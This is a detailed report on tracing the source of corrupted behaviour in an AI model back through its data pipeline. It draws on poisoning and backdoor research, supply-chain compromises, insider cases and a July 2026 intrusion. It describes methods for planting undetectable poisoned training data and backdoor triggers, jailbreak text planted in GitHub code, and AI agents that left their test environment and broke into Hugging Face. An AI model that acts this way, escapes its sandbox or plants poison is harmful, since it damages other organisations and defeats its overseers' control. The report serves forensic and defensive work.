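The company's records may show who wrote, uploaded or approved each file, so a manager who saw the unreviewed list could read it as a list of 300 suspicious acts by employees. Shan and colleagues warned in 2021 that false positives in traceback could lead to false accusations.

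The mistakes will probably also be concentrated among certain employees. A tool like CodeTracer picks files that look like the insecure code, so it will tend to flag the work of people who write about that kind of flaw, such as security engineers who prepare tests or teaching examples. One of them might appear on the list 20 times without having done anything wrong. A repeated name is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless it also appears repeatedly among the 120 confirmed files.

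Some precautions take little effort. The company can replace names with code numbers before anyone reviews the files, and have two people judge each file separately. It can also mix in randomly chosen unflagged files, because reviewers who know that a tool has flagged every file may just agree with it. The reviewers need a written definition of a bad file, for example one in which the trigger comment comes just before insecure code that nothing in the file explains or corrects.

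A confirmed file shows only that its content could have taught the assistant the behaviour. It doesn't show how the file got into the training set, and an engineer may have copied it from a public site in good faith. The tool will also have missed some bad files. If it misses 3% of them, its worst rate in the main CodeTracer tests, about four more remain in the training set.

### Data that looks harmless

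Manual review works only if a reader can see what is wrong with a bad example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training data that readers cannot recognise. They told a model to keep its answers short and to write with affection for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They had it answer up to 52,000 ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature, then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it.

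Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. After training on the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites, while a model trained on clean data almost never did. When another model reworded every training answer, the rate fell only to 60%. No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even with a full description of the attack, and the filters flagged clean data about as often.

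The method also worked as a backdoor, making models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. But Draganov and colleagues did not try to transfer insecure coding, so nobody knows whether the method works for the invented assistant's behaviour. They also found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. So a stranger who slips a few files into public repositories probably could not use this method, but a supplier who delivers a whole dataset could, as could an insider who controls the model that writes the company's synthetic data.

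Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on it. In the original experiment, a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a model trained on those lists came to prefer cats. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

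Subliminal learning also usually depended on the system prompt. In one case, a model named wolves 50% of the time when it had the same system prompt as in training, and 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training task, although in one of them a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. A company that trains all the weights has less reason to worry about subliminal learning than one that uses LoRA, so a company should know which method it uses.

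Models can also learn bad behaviour by generalising from individually harmless examples. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two such datasets by Betley and colleagues, one of facts about Hitler, which makes a model adopt his persona, and one about Israeli dishes. A language model told the nature of the attack caught every poisoned example in both. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught all of them in the first dataset and none in the second. An investigator has an advantage over a filter that runs before training, because they already know what the assistant does wrong and can look for examples related to it.

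Training data can look harmless and still do damage, even without an attacker. *Follow the Gradient* describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who chose 100 harmless training examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Many were lists or mathematics questions. A model trained on them complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. So a company can't rule out the data as the cause just because reviewers read it and find nothing wrong. It can retrain with one whole source left out at a time, which shows which source matters even if nobody can identify the bad examples in it.

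### Pretraining data, missing data and false reports

If the behaviour was already present before post-training, the engineers have to search the pretraining data. Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens would make about 6 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At the speed *Follow the Gradient* reports, scoring them all would take about 52,000 chip-hours, or $130,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri use. A large company can afford that, but false flags are a harder problem. A tool that wrongly flags 0.05% of clean documents would flag 3 million of them, and if an attacker had planted 250, only about one flagged document in 12,000 would be the attacker's. Reading only the closest matches would take less time, but might miss the planted documents.

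Sometimes the company does not have the training data, because the attacker deleted it or because the company downloaded a finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests whether various methods can recover the trigger from the model alone, using about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of these models also scored very differently on truthfulness tests or became easier to talk into giving harmful answers. A company without the data could look for such side effects. A recovered trigger helps to explain the behaviour, but it does not show who put it there.

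Someone could also mislead the investigation with a fabricated report. CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the reported output, whether or not the assistant produced it. An employee who wanted to frame a colleague could therefore report a bad suggestion that resembles the colleague's code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a person check each report. The company should go further and use only outputs that it can reproduce on the saved checkpoint. In the invented case, it has 430 insecure outputs from its own tests, so it does not need users' reports.

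### Looking for a cause in code or settings

If no examples account for the behaviour, the fault may be in the code that processed the data or trained the model. Traceback tools can mislead investigators because they always rank some examples highest, even when the data is not to blame. Investigators can check for this by running the tool on an output that needs no special explanation, such as one of the two insecure answers that the previous release gave when the comment was present. If the tool flags about as many files as it did for the corrupted behaviour, its list is weak evidence about the cause.

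Shan and colleagues suggest using their method to check whether poisoning is involved at all. After the first round of clustering, if the error changes whichever cluster is unlearned, it depends on the data as a whole and probably does not come from poison. In their tests, the method never misidentified ordinary mistakes or attacks that altered only the input as poisoning. But poison spread evenly through the data, as in Phantom Transfer, could look the same as no poison.

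A more direct test is to repeat the post-training with raw data from either the previous release or the faulty one, and code from either one. The engineers train all four combinations from the same starting model, then run the trigger test on each result. "Code" here includes filters, labelling rules, training scripts and settings.

| Which runs write insecure code after the comment? | Likely cause |
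|---|---|
| Both runs with the new data | Bad examples in the data |
| Both runs with the new code | A change to code or settings |
| Only the run with new data and new code | A combination, such as a supplier's programming lessons and a broken filter |
| All four | The starting model |
| None | Something outside the rerun, such as a checkpoint that somebody edited or replaced |

Four full training runs are expensive. The engineers could save time by starting from the last good checkpoint, if the cause was introduced after it, or by using a smaller model, though that might not show the behaviour. They should also repeat at least the run that combines the new data with the new code, because training involves chance and a single run without the behaviour is weak evidence.

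If the code is responsible, the engineers can list every change since the previous release and test them by halves, as they did with the checkpoints. They should read the code that ran, which can differ from the version in the company's repository. Small changes can have large effects. A script that reverses which answer in a pair counts as better would teach the model to prefer the worse one. A sampling setting could make the model see one small source 50 times as often as intended, giving a few bad examples the effect of hundreds. OpenAI's models got their goblins from a setting of this kind, a reward for a playful style. The examples may look fine in all these cases, because the fault lies in how the pipeline used them.

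## Finding where the corruption entered the pipeline

Reviewers have confirmed 120 bad files in the invented company's training set. The main test for how they got there is to check the stored output of each pipeline stage and find where the files first appear. If they were already in the original download, they came from outside, but if they first appear later, they entered within the company's own systems.

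### Comparing the files with each stage's output

The eight stages run in a fixed order, so the engineers can halve the possibilities with each comparison, as they did with the checkpoints. They need at most three comparisons.

| Stored output searched | Bad files found | Where they could have entered |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | 0 of 120 | Label, merge, tokenise or train |
| After merging | 120 of 120 | Label or merge |
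| After labelling | 0 of 120 | Merge |

This shortcut assumes that a file stays in the data once it has entered, which may be wrong. Suppose the files came from a public site and the filter discarded them, but the merge job then read an old, unfiltered folder by mistake. The three comparisons would give the same results, even though the files came from outside. So the engineers should also search the raw store and the deduplicated data. In the invented case, they find none of the 120 files in either place, so the merge step remains the first place where they appear.

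Searching for exact copies can miss files because the pipeline's stages change them. If a script alters the line breaks or attaches a label, the file's hash no longer matches. Engineers can give each example a permanent ID number when it arrives, or strip out the formatting before they compute hashes. They can also look for files that share many short runs of words. A missed match makes a file from outside look as if it was added inside the company. To check their method, the engineers can pick 120 ordinary files from the merged set and trace them back the same way. If nearly all of those turn up in the raw store but the bad files don't, that suggests the bad files entered the pipeline at a later stage.

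Files can first appear at the merge step in at least three ways. Someone may have written them straight into the merged set, added a folder to the list that the merge job reads, or changed the merge script. The saved job settings and code versions should show which. An added folder might hold a supplier's delivery that skipped the filter, so someone outside the company may have written files that first appeared inside its systems.

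The same comparison can find bad files that traceback missed. The engineers list every file in the merged set that has no match in any approved input. Unlike CodeTracer's results, this list does not depend on what the files contain.

If the cause is a change to code or settings, the engineers search the version history instead of the stored outputs. They find the first version with the fault and check whether it came through the company's own repository or arrived with an outside software library.

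### The records this needs

The comparison works only if the company kept the output of each stage and can show that nobody has altered the copies. The main official guidance on such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The record that takes the fewest resources to keep is a hash list. When a stage finishes, a job computes the hash of every output file and saves the list somewhere that the pipeline cannot write to. With one file per example, a list of 32-byte hashes for 2,000,000 examples takes about 64 megabytes. If the files that the merge job read do not match the labelling stage's list, a person or process changed them between the two stages. A hash cannot show who made a change or why, and an authorised correction changes it just as an attack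 does.

Dataset versioning keeps every version of a dataset and records the earlier version and the job that produced each one. Engineers can then see what changed between two versions, as they would with code. The agencies advise storing each changed item as a new entry with the change documented. They also advise checking the database's cryptographic certificate when a training run starts, and aborting the run if the check fails.

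Companies usually keep their code in Git, a system that records each saved change as a commit with an author's name. Git copies that name from a setting on the author's computer. Anyone who can upload commits can enter a colleague's name and email address there, so an unsigned author name doesn't prove who made the change. When an author signs a commit, their computer uses a private key to produce a signature for that change, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved exactly that change, but that person could be a thief who has the engineer's laptop. The agencies also recommend that whoever revises training data sign each revision.

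Build records describe how an automated system turned its inputs into a finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework, grades them. The first level requires a record, the second requires the build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key away from the people who run the builds, so they cannot forge records. Another framework, in-toto, covers a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that names the steps and who may perform each one. Each step produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a checker confirms that the outputs of one step are the inputs of the next. Both frameworks come from ordinary software but could also describe data jobs. In the invented pipeline, the chain would break at the merge step, because its record would list files that no earlier step had produced.

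Model signing applies the same idea to a finished model. The developer signs the hashes of all the model's files, and anyone who loads the model can check that the files have not changed. This would catch a swapped checkpoint, but a model trained on poisoned data would still have a valid signature.

All of these records are files that an intruder or an administrator could edit. A tamper-evident log exposes such edits because each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who wants to hide a change to an old entry must also change every later one. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, even rewriting the later entries will not hide the change. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of data changes so that no single person or organisation can alter the data unnoticed.

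There are few public figures on how many AI companies keep these records for training data, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Amazon Web Services says that its customers lack even histories of model versions. LiteLLM, a popular open-source library that connects applications to AI services, began signing its container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) only after attackers published malicious versions in March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). An investigator should expect gaps and find out early which stages have no stored output, because the point of entry can only be narrowed down to the stages between two stored copies.

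### Poisoned public data

If the bad files had been in the raw store, the engineers would have looked up the web address and download time of each one. The address may lead to someone who did nothing wrong.

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. Whoever controls an address can change the page after the dataset's curator has checked it, which security researchers call split-view poisoning. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was practical. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that about $60 spent on expired web domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. That would be at least 40,000 images. A curator can prevent this by publishing a hash of the contents next to each address. The hash also helps an investigator,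 because a mismatch with the company's stored copy shows that the page changed after the curator listed it.

A second method is to edit a Wikipedia page just before it is copied. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can get an edit into the dataset before volunteers undo it. According to the NSA sheet, attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so an investigator can see which account made the edit and how long it lasted.

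Data from a general web crawl is harder to check because there is no approved original to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting an item only when it appears on many different websites, but automated commenting weakens that defence. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often text planted in a public comment section would end up in training data. Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of crawled pages, extraction tools kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then survived filtering. Together, these rates mean that planted text could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages and post on the 6,000 or so that have comment sections, which a program could do. The company's provenance record would then list 250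 unrelated websites whose owners had not written the text.

Organised attempts to poison public data are already under way. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, gives website owners a link to an endless supply of poisoned text and code, which they can pass to AI companies' web crawlers. Futurism quotes the project's stated aim of inflicting "damage on machine intelligence systems". It also repeats a claim in The Register, from one anonymous source inside the project, that the organisers work for major US AI companies.

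Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds of those contained false facts, misused software functions or broken logic. The public cleaning steps used for StarCoder2, an open code model, check whether code is well formed, not whether it works, so they kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Six language models were poor substitutes for the human reviewers. Using the same definitions of a defect, the models agreed only slightly to moderately with the humans, who agreed almost perfectly with each other.

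The project's known reach is small so far. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, all from the developer's own feed. They didn't train a model on the material, so its effect is unknown. Its errors are general, so they would not explain a fault that depends on one comment, like the invented assistant's.

Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so an investigator who finds one bad file cannot search for copies of it elsewhere or download it again from the same address. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on crawl records instead. They did fully trace a page from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps data-collecting programs in a maze of generated pages. It was the one Nepenthes page they found among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to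 the second, so both came from the same download.

The best-known report of a commercial model learning planted text concerns DeepSeek-R1. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The security company Lakera says the incident involved hidden prompts in code comments that poisoned a fine-tuned model. On that account, the text might have entered at a later stage of training, or even in someone else's pipeline.

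Banerjee and Aarne cite an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes largely from the person who planted the text. Outsiders cannot run the entry test because DeepSeek has not published its training data. A chatbot with web search might also retrieve such text while answering a question, without having learned it in training. DeepSeek could settle whether the text entered its training data by searching its stored data for it.

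### Compromised suppliers

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malicious code searched each computer that installed it for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent what it found to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

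LiteLLM's developers found the point of entry with a version of the same test. The source code on GitHub was clean but the packages on PyPI were not, and initial evidence suggested that the attackers had skipped the official build process and uploaded the packages directly. The developers believe the attackers got the credentials to do this through Trivy, a security scanner that ran as part of LiteLLM's release process. They also checked earlier releases, from version 1.78.0 onwards. They hashed each published file, searched it for known signs of the attack, and found that its contents matched the corresponding commit.

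Signatures did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October 2026, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. It correctly identified the pipeline that had made the file, but the attackers had corrupted that pipeline. The developers later said that some assumptions in the status updates they published during the investigation were wrong. A company that relies on a supplier's first explanation of an attack may therefore start its own investigation in the wrong place.

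Attacks like these can corrupt a model even if the supplier sends no bad data. A company might use LiteLLM in a job that has a language model grade or rewrite training examples. The malicious version could steal that job's login, which the attackers could later use to write to the merged set. The test would correctly show that the files first appeared inside the company, under one of its own service accounts, even though the break-in began with a software supplier.

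One confirmed victim of the March attack was Mercor, which recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to produce training data for AI companies. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The Record reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta had stopped its projects with the company indefinitely.

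In June, after an investigation with outside forensic experts, Mercor (2026) announced that the attack had affected sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and had very little effect on customers. Mercor has reported data theft, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered training data. But a stolen login that lets an attacker read a dataset sometimes lets them change it too. To be sure the data wasn't altered, a customer would need to compare the files it received after the break-in with hashes of the supplier's files from before it.

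Mercor says the impact on customers was small partly because many of them run the work on their own platforms. That arrangement limits what a thief can take from Mercor, but it also affects how a customer should interpret the entry test. If a supplier delivers finished files, any bad examples will already be in them when they reach the raw store. If the supplier's experts log in to the customer's platform and write examples there, bad examples will first appear at the labelling stage or later. The same person at the same supplier could cause both problems, but only the first would look like a fault from outside.

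### What the entry point does not show

Even if the files were already in the raw store, an employee may have posted them on a public site. Poison Fountain is the closest to a real example, if its organisers do work at AI companies, although it targets the whole industry. The files may suggest inside knowledge, for instance if every one narrowly passes a filter whose rules the company has never published. But an intruder can steal those rules, as in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, and an outsider's files may pass the filter by luck.

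An intruder can also make an internal change look like public data by writing files straight into the raw store. The company should compare the store with the log of the job that fetched the data, which should list an address, a time and a hash for every file. If a file has no entry, nobody downloaded it in the normal way. If it has an entry, engineers can look for the same page in an independent archive such as Common Crawl. A match strongly supports the explanation that the corruption came from the public web, but a missing page means little because no archive holds the whole web.

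When files first appear at a later stage, an employee, an intruder with a stolen login or a faulty AI agent could have produced the same result. But the entry point narrows the search to accounts that could write to the merged set between the labelling job and the merge, and the company can then examine those accounts' access logs.

Mixing and rewriting data with AI causes the most trouble for the test because it can remove the link between a bad example and its source. Many companies have a language model rephrase web pages or write new examples based on them. In the experiments on planted comments, such rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. A rewritten claim no longer shares the wording of the comment it came from, so a search for shared wording would find its earliest match in the output of the company's own model,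 making an outside attack look like an internal failure.

The company can make corruption easier to trace by attaching to every generated example its source IDs, its prompt, and the version of the model that wrote it. If a bad example's sources are clean, engineers should suspect the prompt or the model. If the example draws on ten sources, they can regenerate it with one source left out each time and see when the bad line disappears. They should run each test several times because the model's output varies.

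## Finding out whose account, person or AI agent made the change

The 120 bad files in the invented case first appear in the output of the merge job, so the next records to read are that stage's access logs, which list the requests made to a system. A useful entry gives the time, account, action, file and network address of a request. The merge ran under a service account, and four engineers and a coding agent all held its token, a long string that works as a password for programs. The log shows that the token was used at 03:10 from an address that had never appeared there before.

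To find the culprit, investigators have to trace the action in that entry to an account, the account to a device, and the device to whoever or whatever was operating it.

| Link | Records that support it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Action to account | Access logs, signed commits, job records | Missing or deleted logs; names that a user can edit |
| Account to device | Network addresses, laptop certificates, records on the laptop itself | Shared service accounts, stolen credentials, services that hide an address |
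| Device to person or program | Cameras, door records, messages, records of agent runs | Borrowed or remotely controlled devices; access so wide that it excludes nobody |

### From the action to an account

Investigators should find out early what the log covers. Cloud storage services usually record changes to settings, but many record reads and writes of individual files only if the customer has turned that option on. The company might therefore know that the account logged in at 03:10 but not which files it wrote. The storage system's timestamps can help, because they show when the 120 files last changed, unless a later copying job reset them.

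The login time can also be misleading. Servers usually record time in UTC, so a login at 03:10 may have happened at 20:10 the previous evening in San Francisco (in summer) or 08:40 in Bangalore. Companies often schedule heavy jobs for the night, so the service account may be busy at that hour every day. Three months of earlier entries would quickly show whether it is.

The log entry leads to a service account with five known holders. They were given its token, but many more people may have been able to copy it. Engineers paste tokens into settings files, chat messages and scripts, and backups preserve them long after someone deletes the original. The company should search these places for the token and add everyone who could read a copy to the list of holders. If each holder had used a separate token, the log could have shown whose token was used to make the change.

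If log entries are missing, investigators need to know whether they were ever recorded. If someone changed the log's settings, another log may have recorded who did it. Some details in a log don't prove who made a change, because a user may be able to type in whatever they like, as with the author's name on an unsigned Git commit.

### From the account to a device

An internet address identifies a connection, which may serve one laptop, a household or an office of 5,000 people. A virtual private network (VPN) passes its customers' traffic through its own machines, so a log records the VPN's address instead of the customer's. The unfamiliar address in the invented case could belong to an intruder, an engineer in a hotel, an engineer trying to hide, or a rented cloud machine running the coding agent.

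Public registers show which organisation owns an IP address. If the owner is the company's own cloud provider, the company's records should show which of its machines had the address at 03:10. If the owner is a home broadband provider, only that provider knows the customer's name, and it will usually want a court order to release it. If the owner is a VPN provider, the company may be unable to trace the connection any further.

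A new address means less if the account often uses new ones. If the coding agent runs on machines that get a new address each time they start, and the log shows a new one every third day, the new address at 03:10 would be unremarkable. If the service account had instead used the same two addresses for a year, the new address would be strong evidence that somebody had taken the token and used it elsewhere.

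Malicious software can copy a token from a laptop without leaving a trace in the service account's log. The corrupted LiteLLM versions of March 2026 searched for that kind of credential. Investigators should therefore examine the four engineers' laptops and the agent's machine, and search all the company's other logs for the new address. If the same address tried several unrelated accounts that night, theft becomes more likely. If one engineer's laptop was asleep at 03:10, the change didn't come from that laptop, but the engineer may have used another computer.

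Some companies give every laptop a certificate, a digital identity stored in a chip that makes it hard to copy, and accept logins only from machines that have one. Investigators can then use the login log to identify the machine. Service accounts often lack this protection because automated jobs have to run on many machines.

### An employee who helped investigate his own theft

A case at Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes wireless equipment, shows how thoroughly an insider can interfere with these records. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer there with administrator access to the company's Amazon cloud servers and its code on GitHub. The US Justice Department calls the company "Company-1" in its documents, but The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* names it. The main sources are two announcements by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District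 of New York, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021) and *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023).

In December 2020, while he was interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He copied 155 code repositories, according to TechTarget, which cites the indictment. He connected through Surfshark, a commercial VPN, to hide his home address. According to court documents that Slashdot quotes, he also set certain logs to expire after one day, which would delete evidence of the intrusion. He changed the names of session files to make his activity look like the work of colleagues.

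By January 2021 Sharp was on the team repairing the damage. Posing as an outside hacker, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, in return for the stolen data and details of a supposed weakness in its systems. The company refused to pay, and he published some of the files.

According to the indictment, his home internet connection failed for a while during the theft, and afterwards his own IP address was visible instead of the VPN's. FBI agents searched his house in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021 and seized a laptop that he had used to steal the data. He told them that he had not used Surfshark, the VPN service, before the company discovered the theft. When they confronted him with records of a Surfshark purchase made through his PayPal account in July 2020, about six months before the theft, he suggested that somebody else had used the account.

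A few days later Sharp began posing as a whistleblower and got news stories published claiming that an unidentified hacker had gained full administrator access to the company's Amazon accounts. The company's share price fell about 20% over two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

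The account alone could not have disproved Sharp's story about a hacker, and even the home address identified only a household. The laptop and the payment record identified Sharp himself. He could edit his employer's logs but not PayPal's. Investigators at the invented company should therefore look for records that none of the token's holders can change, such as those of internet providers, payment companies and phone networks. They will often need the police to get them, since a company cannot usually compel an outside firm to hand over a customer's records.

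The one-day expiry rule is also a reason to copy logs continuously to a store that the pipeline's administrators cannot alter, like the one for the hash lists.

### A trusted maintainer with no known identity

Sharp was an insider who pretended to be an outsider, and the person behind the xz-utils backdoor did the opposite. The xz library compresses files, and many Linux systems include it. Here, "backdoor" means a hidden way into a computer, not a trigger inside an AI model.

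According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021 and more over the next months. In spring 2022, one or more people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list that its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and urged him to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility.

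Jia Tan could add code directly by the end of December 2022 and published a release alone in March 2023. The backdoor followed in February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution. The developer Andres Freund discovered it in late March, before it had reached most users.

Investigators could easily connect the changes to Jia Tan's account because the public record of them was almost complete. The account led to a name and some email addresses, but Cox's timeline does not identify anyone behind them. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses used to press Collin to give way appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably invented for that purpose.

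techyes' *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt* quotes Freund's reasoning about whether somebody had stolen an honest developer's account. The account had been active for weeks, and its owner had written to several mailing lists about supposed "fixes" for problems that the backdoor caused, so Freund thought a compromised computer was the less likely explanation. The invented company can apply the same test. If an engineer defended the merge in a code review or answered questions about it in chat, a stolen token alone does not explain the change. A thief who controlled the engineer's whole laptop could also have written those messages, but would have had to keep impersonating the engineer to people who knew them.

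One harmful change in the xz record lists Collin as the committer, the person who added it to the project. It contained a small typo that disabled a protective feature. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error in Jia Tan's work, although Jia Tan may have forged Collin's name. An investigator who read only that entry could have accused Collin, who was a victim of the attack.

The xz backdoor was insider sabotage for the project itself, since Jia Tan had legitimate access, but a supplier compromise for every company that used the library. An AI company faces the same problem if it accepts code from volunteers it has never met or hires labelling contractors without checking who they are, because its records may correctly trace a change to a false identity.

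### From the device to a person

Even when investigators know which device a change came from, someone other than its assigned user may have been using it. Camera footage and door records can help, but people can falsify those too. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer had a colleague scan his badge at the office three times so that he seemed to be there, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

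A criminal case involving OpenAI shows how investigators build this link from several kinds of record. On 30 September 2026 staff found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and the charges are unproven, so what follows is the prosecution's account.

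The room had no camera when someone planted the device, about two days before its discovery according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Other cameras had recorded the engineer near the room, which he had no authority to use, nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He had also asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and where the company's leaders met. Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account associated with his wife received prompts about building and concealing an audio recorder.

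OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera recorded the engineer entering and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found his identity card, his wallet and another recorder like the one in the conference room. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from and who had planted it.

The evidence varies in strength. Many people walk past a conference room, so his presence nearby would mean little without the rule barring him from the room. The chatbot prompts came from an account in another person's name, so a court would want to know who typed them. The footage suggests that he knew something was behind the television, but it does not show him installing it. The similar recorder in a bag with his identity card is harder to explain as coincidence.

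OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). At a hearing in late November, a prosecutor said investigators had since found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's own devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also said they knew of no evidence of espionage. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

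In a training pipeline, the company can do the equivalent of adding a camera by leaving the old token working but connecting it to a copy of the data that no training job reads. It can then record every detail of the next attempt to use the token. This works only if few people know about the change, and a careful saboteur may never use the token again.

The case against the engineer is also stronger because only executives and their assistants could book the room. Training data is often open to far more people. If 300 employees could read the settings file that contained the token, knowing that one of them had access doesn't distinguish that person from the other 299. Weak coincidences are also common in a group that large. If one employee in 50 is normally online at 03:10, about six of the 300 would match by chance. The same match among four engineers would be more informative, though still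 far from proof.

### An AI agent that left 17,600 traces

An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, showed that an AI agent can leave an extremely detailed record and still be hard to trace to anyone.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's internal infrastructure and ran the whole attack. The company used a language model to read more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the sequence in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run an openly available model on its own machines. An AI company that expects to investigate its own pipeline should have such a model ready.

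*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or almost three a minute. Hugging Face recovered the record of these actions from the agents' own logs on an outside machine they had used as a base, and matched it with its own system logs.

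Hugging Face therefore knew in great detail what the intruder had done, but in its 16 July disclosure it still could not identify who ran the agents. It did not know which language model powered them, or even whether the model was a commercial service or one that anyone could download. Many of the names and addresses in the logs led to third parties because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and machines.

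The missing records were at OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents had left their test environment. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.

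The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They alerted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

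The matching credentials alone would have been only suggestive, since two unrelated attackers can obtain the same ones. OpenAI treated them only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The matching storage account and the appearance of OpenAI's own system name are much harder to explain by chance. Each company held only part of the evidence, so neither could have made the match alone. If the unfamiliar address in the invented case belongs to another firm, the investigators should consider asking that firm what its records show for 03:10.

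An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led OpenAI's responders to agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they found an unauthorised account in an internal system and took that system offline, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

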